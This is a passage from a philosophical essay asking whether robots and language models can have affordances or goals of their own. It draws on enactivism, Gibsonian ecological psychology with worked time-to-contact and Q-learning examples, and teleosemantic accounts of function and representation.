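Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued that a system can be cognitive without producing itself. They imagined a robot that keeps moving around on a table without falling off. In their terms, it is cognitive because it uses what it senses to choose actions that keep it within these limits. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then count as cognitive on that side and stop counting as cognitive when it crossed the middle, although the crossing would matter only to the experimenter.

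This is a good reply to invented limits, but it is less convincing for a flat battery, because the robot really does stop. Defenders then have to rely on precariousness and say that a stopped robot still exists, whereas a stopped organism doesn't. Frozen bacteria complicate this, since laboratories can revive them after years. A defender can answer that the cold protects the cell, which would soon fall apart if thawed without food. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the difference between the cell and the robot less absolute than Jonas's contrast suggests.

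Giving the robot needs in software doesn't remove the problem. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that the inputs affect its behaviour, but they regard the talk of hunger as metaphor, because the numbers represent hunger only to the people who interpret them. They would presumably say the same of the simulated robot described earlier, which had to keep certain internal variables in balance.

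The vision-language model doesn't even have a battery level to maintain, as the robot does. Ziemke and Sharkey wrote in 2001 that if a conversational program had a perceptual world at all, that world would be very unlikely to contain chairs, because the program can't sit on them. On this view, a chair still offers today's models nothing, even though they answer questions about chairs far better than programs did then.

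### What an artificial agent would need

Froese and Ziemke leave open the possibility that things could have significance for an artificial system, but they set two requirements for sense-making. The system must generate its own identity "at some level of description", which they call constitutive autonomy, and it must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. They hold that both requirements are necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient, and they expect enactivists to add more.

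Generating its own identity is the harder requirement for an artificial system to meet. An engineer who assembles a robot has decided what the robot is. Artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies the more successful designs, doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to specify the individuals it selects among. To meet the requirement, an engineer would have to design an environment in which agents form by themselves. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. Researchers can study regulation separately by imposing a limit from outside, but the resulting system only models adaptivity and has no concerns of its own.

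It is also unclear what counts as self-production. Biologists disagree about whether multicellular animals are autopoietic as wholes, and a theory that left it unclear whether dogs have affordances would be of little use. Varela's broader notion of autonomy requires only that a system's processes depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognisable unit. This covers dogs, but Varela also applied it to nervous systems and even social systems. If so many kinds of processes can qualify, it is harder to rule out all electronic systems in advance.

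López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) say in *A Matter of Time* that a synthetic, non-living system could count as an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had norms based on its own viability, and used what it sensed to act in anticipation of possible futures. In their view, present machines fall short because of how people build them, not because of what they are made of.

Their paper also makes the account of living systems more demanding. It separates four conditions that other writers often run together:

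- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints on which its existence depends.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends towards states that keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what may happen, using an organisation that it has produced itself.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change which features of its surroundings are relevant to it and what it is able to do about them.

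López-Díaz and Gershenson treat self-maintenance as the foundation of biological agency, but not as sufficient for it. They discuss polymer vesicles, tiny artificial compartments that grow and reproduce, and decline to call them full agents because nothing suggests that the vesicles act in anticipation.

The title refers to López-Díaz and Gershenson's point about time. A part of a cell works on one timescale, decays on another, and takes a certain time to replace. The cell survives only if the replacement arrives before the old part fails. This makes precariousness more definite, because an investigator can ask how long each part lasts and what renews it. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several measures of this kind, but as a research programme, not as results. The paper refines the older view but gives critics of that view no reason to drop their objections.

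### Goals, actions and affordances

Roli and colleagues link self-maintenance to affordances through goals. They describe affordances as opportunities or obstacles for an agent pursuing its goals. The agent chooses an action based on its goal. The action changes the surroundings, or what the agent perceives of them, and so changes the affordances. The agent may then act differently or take up another goal.

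For example, a thirsty dog goes down to a river. From the bank it smells a dead fish that it couldn't smell from the path, and it eats the fish before drinking. Its goal led to an action, the action revealed an affordance, and the affordance gave it a new goal. Roli and colleagues conclude that goals, actions and affordances presuppose one another, so none of the three can come first.

This view seems to conflict with Gibson, who held that a postbox affords posting even to someone with no letter. The conflict is smaller if an affordance depends on the kinds of goals an animal can have rather than on what it wants at the moment. A river then affords drinking to a dog whether or not the dog is thirsty. But a thing that can't have goals would still have no affordances, however well it detected water.

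Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms are in this position. Wanting something requires goals that matter to the one who wants it, and in their view only self-maintaining organisms have such goals. Nothing matters to an algorithm, so it has no affordances of its own and can identify only those that its programmers defined in advance or that follow from their definitions. (They also argue that nobody could list all the uses of an object, which is a claim about what algorithms can do.)

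This conclusion depends largely on how affordances are defined. Someone who defines them as a fit between body and surroundings can accept everything Roli and colleagues say about goals and still say that the dock affords charging to the robot. The two sides would then be using the word differently, and beyond that would disagree only about whether the dock is significant for the robot.

One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from its own organisation and history. But a robot with memory can respond differently to the same input depending on its past, as Ziemke and Sharkey had already noted about learning robots. That past consists of earlier inputs, but a critic could say something similar about a bacterium's.

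One of the three, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, later set out the contrast between organisms and algorithms at greater length. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists three differences:

- **Self-manufacture:** an organism makes itself and can therefore set its own goals. An algorithm gets its task and its computing environment from somebody else.
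- **Embodiment:** engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can, whereas an organism has no such division.
- **Size of world:** an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading and it has to work out what its problems are. An algorithm works with data that somebody has already made explicit.

Jaeger holds that putting an algorithm into a robot does not make it an agent. He expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

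The argument about affordances rests mainly on self-manufacture, which is supposed to give an organism its own goals. The size of the world matters less here. A robot in an unfamiliar home also has to cope with poor and misleading information, even if its program receives all of it as numbers. If the robot coped perfectly, Jaeger would still say that it had no goal of its own.

### Whether a robot has an Umwelt

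Uexküll had reached a similar conclusion by comparing how machines and animals are formed. A watchmaker makes the parts of a watch and then assembles them, whereas a newt develops its organs outwards from a single cell. In 1928 he wrote that a machine follows human rules, which only people can change, and that it can neither grow nor repair itself.

Ziemke and Sharkey asked how far this still applied to robots that learn. In one of their examples, Phil Husbands and his colleagues used artificial evolution to produce controllers for a robot with a camera, which had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. Evolution selected both the network and the parts of the image that it used. The controllers often relied on only two pixels. The experimenters hadn't chosen those pixels as signs of a triangle, and they had difficulty working out how the controllers used them.

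Ziemke and Sharkey concluded that Uexküll's description no longer fits such machines completely. The robot's rules are not simply human rules, and its responses depend on its own past. Like the tick, it responds to very few signals. But people chose the triangle as its goal, and reaching it did nothing to keep the robot in existence. Ziemke and Sharkey turned to the living body and to the work of Maturana and Varela to account for the remaining difference.

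Claus Emmeche, writing in the same journal issue, asked a different question, about a *felt* Umwelt. Biologists can study an Umwelt from outside if it is the set of signals that an organism picks out and uses to maintain itself. But if it has to include feeling, neither the two pixels nor an ability to repair itself would settle whether a robot has one.

Froese and Ziemke's reconstruction of Uexküll's reasoning starts from experience. We know from our own lives that we are more than mechanisms, and we perceive other animals as agents. It is therefore reasonable, they say, to suppose that an animal's behaviour takes place in a world that exists for it. But people readily perceive robots as agents too, and Jaeger himself warns that humans tend to see agency everywhere and are easily fooled.

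### Whether the significance comes from the observer

A sceptic can apply Jaeger's warning to the bacterium too. A biologist who watches the cell drift towards sugar says that the sugar is good for it, just as a robot's owner who watches it reach the dock says that charging is good for it. In both cases, the observer has picked out a state, such as staying alive or having a full battery, and judged events by whether they lead to it. Kant's related doubt was that, although we can't understand organisms without the idea of purpose, the idea belongs to our way of judging them.

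Defenders of this view reply that the two standards depend on observers differently. If the owner decides to test how long the battery lasts, returning to the dock becomes a failure. But no decision by the biologist can make starvation help the cell maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that an investigator can test for closure by disabling a part and checking whether the rest of the system restores or replaces it. In their account, systems such as flames and hurricanes persist for a time but don't produce and repair the constraints that sustain them.

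The observer still has a role. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the investigator must first choose a boundary and a timescale, and that any claim of closure is relative to these choices. Froese and Ziemke make a similar concession with the phrase "at some level of description". But once somebody has made the choices, whether the cell regenerates the part doesn't depend on the observer.

So the reply shows that the cell and the robot really differ, but not that the difference creates a norm. The sceptic can agree that the cell keeps itself going and still deny that anything goes *well* for it when it succeeds. A defender may answer that "good for the cell" means "helps the cell to keep itself going". That definition makes the claim true, but significance then amounts to much less than the word "matters" suggests.

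### Goals other than survival

Organisms also do many things that don't help them survive. The tick drinks blood, lays her eggs and dies, so her one meal serves her offspring more than herself. Bees die defending the hive, and people smoke, climb mountains and spend years on chess.

Jaeger says in a footnote that inclusive fitness explains most cases of self-sacrifice, in which organisms give up their lives for the benefit of offspring, relatives or other members of their species. He treats human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort, because a person has to overcome an innate drive to survive.

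This explains how such behaviour could evolve, but it changes the standard from the tick's need to maintain herself to the survival of her relatives. It also brings in evolutionary history, whereas autopoiesis was supposed to identify a living thing by its present organisation. A defender could treat the whole lineage as the thing that maintains itself, and Kant said that a tree produces its species as well as itself. But then it is less clear that the food is significant for the individual tick.

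Defenders of the view could instead say that self-maintenance makes it possible to have goals without being the aim of every goal. Froese and Ziemke claim only that constitutive autonomy is necessary, which leaves room for a person to care about chess. This version fits human life much better, but it needs a further argument for why something that doesn't maintain itself could never care about chess. The original argument based significance on what helps or harms survival, which doesn't explain why losing a game matters.

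### Significance without experience

The remaining objection is that nothing matters to a being without experience. If a bacterium has no experience, it may repair itself and swim towards food without caring about either. Using words such as "concern" and "perspective" would then wrongly attribute a point of view to a chemical process.

Defenders generally try to separate significance from consciousness. Roli and colleagues say that an organism's "choice" requires no awareness or mental states, and Jaeger says that natural agency requires neither cognition nor intention. The example of the sleeper in the room with carbon monoxide gives them little support, because a critic can point out that she would otherwise have woken up, while a bacterium that never has any experience has no such future to lose.

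Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim about precarious existence doesn't follow by logical necessity and doesn't explain why there is anything it is like to be a living thing. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent it makes the theory. That is a fair way to assess a theory, but a sceptic who finds another theory equally coherent has no reason to prefer theirs.

If significance requires experience, self-maintenance is the wrong criterion for having affordances. A bacterium that feels nothing would have no affordances in the full sense, even though it maintains itself and can die, while a conscious machine would have them even if its owner could switch it off for a year and restart it unharmed.

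## The view that a fit between body and surroundings is enough

Ecological psychologists, who continue Gibson's work, don't need to mention self-repair or experience to explain how an animal gets through a gap. The gap has to fit the animal's body and abilities, and something in the light has to reveal the fit. A robot can apparently meet both conditions. If it is narrow enough for a doorway and steers by light that reveals the opening, on this view the doorway affords it passage and the robot perceives this, whether or not it gains anything by going through.

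### Direct perception

Gibson called the light that arrives at a point of observation from all the surrounding surfaces the *optic array*. The surfaces structure this light in lawful ways. If a pattern occurs only when a certain kind of surface is present, the pattern "specifies" that surface, and an animal sensitive to the pattern needs no further evidence. Ecological psychologists call such patterns ecological information. They call perception direct when an animal uses this information to control its movements without first building an internal model of the scene.

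Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1981 that an eye detects only light, so the animal must infer what is out there. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied in *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (1981) that laws relate organisms to the affordances of their environments. If a law guarantees that a pattern of light and a surface occur together, the animal does not need to infer the surface from the light.

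The Swedish psychologist Sverker Runeson illustrated the idea of direct perception in 1977 with the polar planimeter, an instrument with two arms and a small wheel. When someone traces the outline of a shape with it, the wheel's rotation gives the area, although the instrument never measures a length or multiplies anything. Runeson suggested that perceptual systems might also register complicated properties in one step. His example makes it plausible that a machine could perceive directly. But the area doesn't matter to the planimeter, so registering a property can't be enough to make that property matter to the system that registers it.

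### Time to contact

When an animal or a camera moves, the pattern of light reaching it changes continuously. Psychologists call this change optic flow. When the observer moves straight ahead, everything in view streams outwards from the point it is heading towards, so the flow specifies the direction of travel. The psychologist David Lee showed in 1976 that the flow also specifies how soon the observer will reach a surface.

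Suppose a small surface of width $S$ lies straight ahead at distance $D$, and the observer approaches at a constant speed $V$. Its visual angle $\theta$, in radians, is approximately $S/D$. As the distance shrinks, the angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta = SV/D^2$. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{S/D}{SV/D^2} = \frac{D}{V},$$

which is the time left before contact. The width has cancelled out, and the observer can obtain the left-hand side from the image alone, without knowing the distance or the speed.

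Suppose a robot moves at 4 cm per second toward a box that is 20 cm wide and 2 m away. The box fills an angle of about 0.2/2 = 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees, and the angle grows at about 0.2 × 0.04/2² = 0.002 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives a time to contact of 0.1/0.002 = 50 seconds, the same as 2 m divided by 4 cm per second. A box twice as wide and twice as far away, approached at twice the speed, produces the same angle and rate of growth, and contact is also 50 seconds away. These two quantities are therefore enough to calculate the time to contact, but not to determine which box is ahead.

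The ratio gives the true time only while the speed stays constant. If the robot is braking, contact will come later than the ratio implies. The rate at which the ratio falls can also be used to judge whether the braking is hard enough. At constant speed, the ratio falls by one second every second. Lee showed that if an observer brakes so that the ratio falls by only half a second every second, the observer will come to rest just as they touch the surface. If the ratio falls faster than that, the observer has to brake harder.

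### A robot that plays tag

William Warren, who had studied stair height relative to leg length, helped to put such rules into a small wheeled robot. *Ecological Robotics* (Duchon, Warren and Kaelbling, 1995) describes the early trials, and a longer paper followed in 1998. The robot had one camera, moved at 4 cm per second and computed the optic flow four times a second. It had no map of the office it moved through, and it didn't identify objects or estimate their distance.

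The robot avoided obstacles by turning to equalise the average flow on the two sides of its view. Nearby surfaces produce faster flow than distant ones, so the robot veered away from whichever side was closer and passed through the middle of gaps. Some bees do the same. The team also tried a rule that turned the robot away from the point with the shortest time to contact, but this worked less smoothly because it used only a small part of the view.

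The robot avoided hands that the experimenters suddenly put in its path. It had trouble with plain chair backs and the darkness under tables, which produce little or no measurable flow. The team had therefore added a reflex that made the robot stop and turn 90 degrees when it detected no flow or when contact was less than a second away, a distance of 4 cm at its speed. In *Real-Time Single-Workstation Obstacle Avoidance Using Only Wide-Field Flow Divergence*, Camus, Coombs and colleagues likewise found that a robot could steer past objects and detect imminent collisions using only the rate at which the flow spreads out.

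In the game of tag, the robot waited for something to move, then turned towards it. An experimenter held the moving object, a textured target. When the target withdrew, the flow contracted and the robot chased it, using Lee's braking rule to touch it gently. The robot backed away if the target approached and the flow expanded. It caught the target in 70% of chases, some of them three or four metres long. Escaping was harder because the robot had to reverse while facing the target, and only 40% of its escapes ended soon after the target stopped approaching.

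Turvey and colleagues wrote that mobile organisms which can pick up optical information will see their environments and adjust their activity to suit. Duchon and colleagues replaced "organisms" with "robots" and called the hypothesis "just as applicable to behavior-based robots as it is to animals". A behaviour-based robot connects its sensors to its motors through simple routines, with no central model. Duchon and colleagues added that any mobile agent able to register optic flow could use such rules after adjusting some constants.

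Duchon and colleagues adopted Warren's notion of an action mode to determine which affordances the robot should use, because the rules don't settle this. A foraging fly uses a flower as food and avoids other surfaces, whereas a tired fly might avoid flowers and settle on something large and still. The flower's affordances stay the same, but the fly's mode determines which of them the fly uses.

The robot's modes were the parts of the game, such as chasing and escaping, and the team wrote the conditions for switching between them. When the time to contact fell below a set value, this counted as a success if the robot was chasing and a capture if it was escaping. So the light specified contact, but the rules people had set for the game determined whether contact was good or bad, and the robot was no worse off for losing.

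### Advice to roboticists

In "Gibsonian affordances for roboticists" (2007), Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey responded to Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, the European group whose robot stored affordances as relations between effects, objects and movements. The group's paper, "To afford or not to afford" (2007), appeared in the same journal issue. Chemero and Turvey objected that an affordance stored inside the robot is a representation. They argued that this makes direct perception impossible and puts a barrier between the robot and its surroundings.

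Chemero and Turvey favoured their own earlier definitions of affordances, as dispositions (Turvey) and as relations (Chemero), because both treat the animal and its environment as a single system. To make the contrast with other definitions precise, they used hypersets. Unlike ordinary sets, hypersets can contain themselves, so they can represent circular definitions in which affordances depend on abilities and abilities depend on affordances. Chemero and Turvey concluded that roboticists do not need to turn affordances into representations to use them, and pointed to robots that already used Gibson's ideas successfully.

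A charging robot that steers by an infrared beacon would follow Chemero and Turvey's advice more closely than one that consults a stored map. Networks that draw an affordance map over the camera image seem to do what Chemero and Turvey thought unnecessary. But their advice is about how a robot should find affordances, so a robot could follow it perfectly and still have nothing to gain from reaching the charger.

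### Which ecological psychologists include machines

Duchon and colleagues explicitly extend affordances to robots. Chemero and Turvey do so in practice by recommending Gibson's concept for building robots, and Ibáñez-Gijón, Díaz and colleagues do the same in *On the Ecological Approach to Information and Control for Roboticists* (2013). They can all do this without claiming that things matter to a robot. Gibson wrote about animals, and Turvey and colleagues (1981) wrote about organisms, so neither can be cited as extending affordances to robots.

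Chemero has since argued, in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), that a science of cognition must focus on humans as embodied, social animals. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he says that language models "don't give a damn", whereas people care about their survival and the world they live in.

This doesn't contradict what Chemero wrote with Turvey, because the robots had bodies and the language models do not. The vision-language model that reports on a kitchen chair has no legs to compare with the height of the seat, and it doesn't create optic flow by moving through the kitchen. It therefore fails the test of fit, whether or not it cares about survival. But if caring about survival is necessary for having affordances, and not just for human intelligence, then fit is not enough and Chemero's remark about survival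 counts against robots as well.

### Keys and thermostats

In Turvey's scheme, a lock has the property of turning for a key of the right shape, the key has the matching property, and together they produce the turning. A thermostat also detects a fall in temperature and responds by switching on the heating. But hardly anyone would say that a lock affords turning to a key, or that a cold room affords heating to a thermostat, in the same sense that a river affords drinking to a dog.

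Turvey's definition excludes both devices because it mentions an animal. It also excludes Duchon's robot for the same reason, so anyone who wants to include the robot but not the key needs another criterion.

One possible criterion is flexible control of action. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues give the example of insects that lose a leg and keep moving because other muscles and limbs take over its work. A key can't do this, and a simple thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. But some robots can adapt to damage. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that found a new way of walking in less than two minutes after they damaged it. Flexibility is a reasonable criterion for *action*, and it excludes keys and simple thermostats. But it doesn't supply the good or ill in Gibson's definition, because Cully's team chose fast walking as the robot's aim.

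A defender could instead treat affordances as a matter of degree, so that a thermostat has them to a very small degree, Duchon's robot to a greater one and a fly to a greater one still. This avoids a sharp boundary, which nature may not contain. But it is unclear what the scale measures. *E. coli* would rank above the robot on what it has at stake, since it can starve, but below it on flexibility of behaviour. It would also rank below the robot on the quality of its information by ecological standards, because a rising concentration of a chemical doesn't always mean food.

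The better reply is to treat value as separate from affordance. A doorway affords passage to a robot that fits through it, whether or not passing through does the robot any good. Warren's ratio for stairs already leaves value out. This departs from Gibson, who, as Şahin and colleagues note, introduced affordances to explain how animals directly perceive the "values" and "meanings" of things. An affordance without value is a more modest idea, and nobody should use it to show that the world has meaning for a robot.

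### Heras-Escribano on norms

Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016) defend a version of this separation in *Are affordances normative?*. They argue that affordances have no standards of correctness, so the possibility of error is not part of what makes something an affordance. In their view, norms apply only when people judge the use of an affordance by social standards. For example, an antique chair in a museum affords sitting to a visitor, and sitting on it is wrong only because of the museum's rules.

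This is an objection to Chemero, whose account depends on abilities that can go wrong. If the objection is right, a robot can have affordances without having a norm of its own. But the same reasoning applies to living things, so a bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical would be wasting energy without making a mistake. That sounds odd, though harm can occur without error, as when someone is poisoned by a mushroom but has broken no rule in eating it.

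Heras-Escribano's 2019 book, *The Philosophy of Affordances*, gives the fuller account, which Sepúlveda–Pedro (2021) reviews from an enactive perspective in *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances*. According to the review, Heras-Escribano regards affordances as dispositions but doesn't want to treat unrealised possibilities as things that exist in the abstract. He therefore borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that a statement about a disposition is an "inference-ticket". Calling a step climbable for someone licenses others to infer that she will get up it if she tries. An engineer could call a step climbable for a robot in the same sense.

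Heras-Escribano also holds that natural selection formed the relations between species and their surroundings that constitute affordances, which makes it harder to include robots in the account. Robots did not evolve, though a defender might say that engineers have done for them what evolution did for animals. Sepúlveda-Pedro thinks the account does include robots, since a machine designed to exploit possibilities for action could count as a perceptual system. He takes this as a reason to reject the account.

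In his view, perceiving requires both efficient use of what the surroundings offer and what he calls affective sentience, a bodily sensitivity through which things go well or badly for an organism by its own standards. An apple is edible for someone partly because her body needs its nutrients, not only because her ancestors evolved to digest fruit. He also objects that natural selection can't explain how individuals develop, improvise and depart from what is typical of their species.

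The point about individuals is sound. A person who develops a nut allergy can no longer eat nuts, though other people can. But this gives no reason to exclude machines, because a robot's body and history can be individual too. Flexibility is not a good reason either, since Sepúlveda-Pedro admits that bacteria have much less of it than more complex organisms. He also claims that non-living systems blindly follow their programming or "the systemic consequences of their complex design", but a critic could describe a bacterium in the same way, with evolution in place of the designer.

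The remaining question is whether a system needs affective sentience to perceive. Duchon and colleagues' work is evidence that steering does not require it, because the same kinds of rule describe how flies and robots turn, brake and approach. But a full account of the fly must also explain why it steers toward one thing rather than another. It looks for flowers when it needs food and for a resting place when it is tired, whereas the robot chased the target because its designers had made it play tag.

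## The view that goals acquired by training are enough

The designers of the tag-playing robot wrote its rules. In reinforcement learning, people choose a reward, and the robot's later behaviour depends on which movements brought that reward in the environment where it practised. Some philosophers think this kind of history can give a machine its own standard of success, even if it never repairs itself and has no life to lose. The idea comes from a theory about living things.

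### Functions from history

On the selected-effects theory, a part's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts, while the noise didn't help. The theory also gives a standard of success, since a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning even if nobody has examined it.

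Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites the example of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore ties functions to particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

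In 1984, Ruth Millikan used functions to explain how a state of mind can be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of such theories, often called teleosemantics. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) gives a version of the standard frog example. Cells in the frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and its tongue strikes. In the past, frogs whose cells fired at shadows went hungry, so frogs whose cells tracked flies left more descendants. That history sets the standard by which the detector is wrong when a frog today strikes at a pellet. Correlation alone can't supply such a standard, since smoke usually accompanies fire but isn't mistaken when there is no fire.

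Millikan focused on whatever uses a signal. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys that respond to one another's calls. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. The same reasoning suits affordances well, because a state that triggers climbing would be correct when climbing would work.

Fred Dretske, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1988, concentrated on what an individual learns. Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Dretske would count its later pecking as an action if some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. The state then represents red pellets, and what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

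Daniel Dennett asked why the bird had to learn this, when evolution or a designer could have set up the same connection. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying but accepts the requirement for the sake of argument. Dretske didn't extend his theory to machines. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning, which is odd, since his own book mentions networks that learn.

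### Which trained systems have goals

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions admit too many machines, such as AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, which means it received the right answer after each attempt and adjusted its connections accordingly. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training strengthened the link from that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything, and it has a function, as a heart does, without being an agent.

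In reinforcement learning, an action affects the situation the system faces next, whereas the label that AlexNet gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Nobody tells the reinforcement learning system which action is correct, so it has to learn from the rewards that follow, and it may need to give up a small reward now to reach a larger one later.

Q-learning, the method used by a network that played Atari video games at human level in 2015, shows how a system can do this. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

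$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its charger, which is at the top of a ramp (the numbers are invented). The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each adjustment covers half of the difference. On the first run, climbing the ramp earns nothing, so its estimate stays at zero. Moving onto the charger then earns 1, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. On the second run, climbing still earns nothing but leads to a place where the best estimate is now 0.5. The difference is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for climbing rises to about 0.23. After enough practice, the final move is worth 1 and the climb 0.9. A five-move route around the ramp is worth 0.9⁴,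 or about 0.66, so the robot learns to take the ramp.

Training has reinforced the climb because it led to the charger. Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when the system produces it because it contributes to later rewards in this way. On his account, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to choose actions through a process that is sensitive to such contributions. An agent has goals as well as functions. A single connection in the network can have a function, but the goal belongs to the whole robot, because the whole robot interacts with its surroundings over a series of moves.

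On this account, the robot that drives to its dock at a preset battery level isn't an agent, because engineers wrote the rule. A robot that learned to do this by reinforcement learning is an agent, and it remains one after engineers switch off further learning. A network trained by supervised learning to copy that robot's moves isn't an agent, even though it behaves the same way. Vision-language-action models that only imitate recorded movements don't meet Butlin's condition either.

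*E. coli* apparently fails too, since it inherits its rule for tumbling. Butlin leaves the biological cases for later work, but says it would support his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. Someone who thinks the bacterium clearly has goals would count that result against his view.

Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that a reinforcement-learning system can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to look ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter about agency itself and requires an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted differently. The Q-learning robot stores the value of each move but has no model of where the move leads, so it would probably not count as an agent on this view.

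### A mistake about a ramp

After training, some pattern of activity in the robot's network correlates with ramps that the robot can climb. I will call this pattern $K$ to avoid describing it in mental terms.

$K$ sets off the climb, and training kept this connection because climbing when $K$ was active led to the charger. One day the robot comes to a polished ramp. The ramp looks like the others, so $K$ becomes active, and the robot drives up, loses its grip and slides back to the bottom. The network had valued the climb at 0.9, but the attempt wastes a move and leaves the robot with the five-move route still to drive, so it was worth at most 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Going round straight away would have been better, at 0.66.

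On the history-based view, this is an error even if nobody notices or is disappointed, because $K$ persisted through training because it tracked ramps the robot could climb, and the robot can't climb this one. If Butlin is right about goals, the error is also the robot's own, because the robot chose the climb as a means to its goal and the climb didn't serve that goal. The engineers may be to blame for letting it practise only on rough ramps, but that doesn't make the error theirs, just as a pupil's mistake is still the pupil's when the teacher is to blame for it.

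The robot's standard can also differ from its owner's. If the owner wanted the ramp kept clear and the robot climbs it to reach the charger, the owner has a complaint, but the robot has made no mistake by its trained standard. If a faulty sensor rewarded the robot during training whenever it touched metal, a robot that parks against a radiator is doing what it learned to do, and the engineers made the mistake. These cases partly answer the worry that a robot's only norm is what its manufacturer wanted.

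It is harder to say exactly what $K$ ought to track. Every practice ramp had both a gentle slope and enough grip. If the function of $K$ is to detect gentle slopes, then $K$ was right about the polished ramp. The frog's detector raises the same difficulty, because it could be for flies or for any small, dark, moving thing. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports that some philosophers at Rutgers University considered the whole programme a failure partly because nobody had solved this problem, though the post itself is more optimistic.

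Millikan's emphasis on the user of a signal helps here. Climbing needs grip, so the robot could never have reached the charger on a gentle slope without grip. But the robot's success also depended on the charger being at the top, and the theory still has to explain why $K$ is about the ramp but not also about the charger's position.

### What a language model's states are about

The vision-language model that reports on a chair has never tried to sit on one and failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final journal version February 2026) that training can connect a language model's internal states to the world. Language models process words as vectors, lists of numbers learned from patterns in text. The grounding problem is whether any of these vectors is about chairs themselves, whatever human readers take the output to mean.

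They answer that a state must carry information about something in the world, and that selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. The causal chain from the thing to the state can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others. Similarly, people who sit on chairs write about them, and the model learns from what they write.

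For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If the language model then answers that a chair with a cracked leg will hold an adult, and the chair won't, the model has failed by a standard that depends on the chair.

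In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that learning to predict text may be enough in some narrow domains. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. They also say that neither cameras nor a body is necessary or sufficient. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels, and putting a language model in a robot doesn't help if a separate program controls the movements.

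They find vision-language-action models more promising, because training can link what these models perceive to what their actions achieve. That description fits models that learn from the results of their own movements better than models that imitate recordings. Under imitation, a state persists because it helps the model match the recording, and the model may never have tried the action.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges the argument on its own terms, concluding that a language model's states represent statistics about words before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning directs them towards human beliefs. If the people ranking answers wrongly believe that a certain stool will hold an adult, they will reward the model for agreeing, and a model that is right about the stool will lose reward. Cojocariu similarly objects that language models derive their history of selection from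 human raters. Selection in frogs does not depend on anyone's beliefs in this way, since a frog that keeps missing flies goes hungry regardless.

These objections are strong where the reward depends on people's opinions. They are weaker against the charging robot, because its reward came from an electrical contact, and whether it could climb a polished ramp did not depend on a rater's approval.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* raises a more basic objection, arguing that words have meanings only through a speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the models understand anything or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what their kind of connection achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would at least allow the model to be right or wrong about what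 the chair offers people, although the model would be no worse off even if it were wrong about every chair.

### A duplicate made by chance

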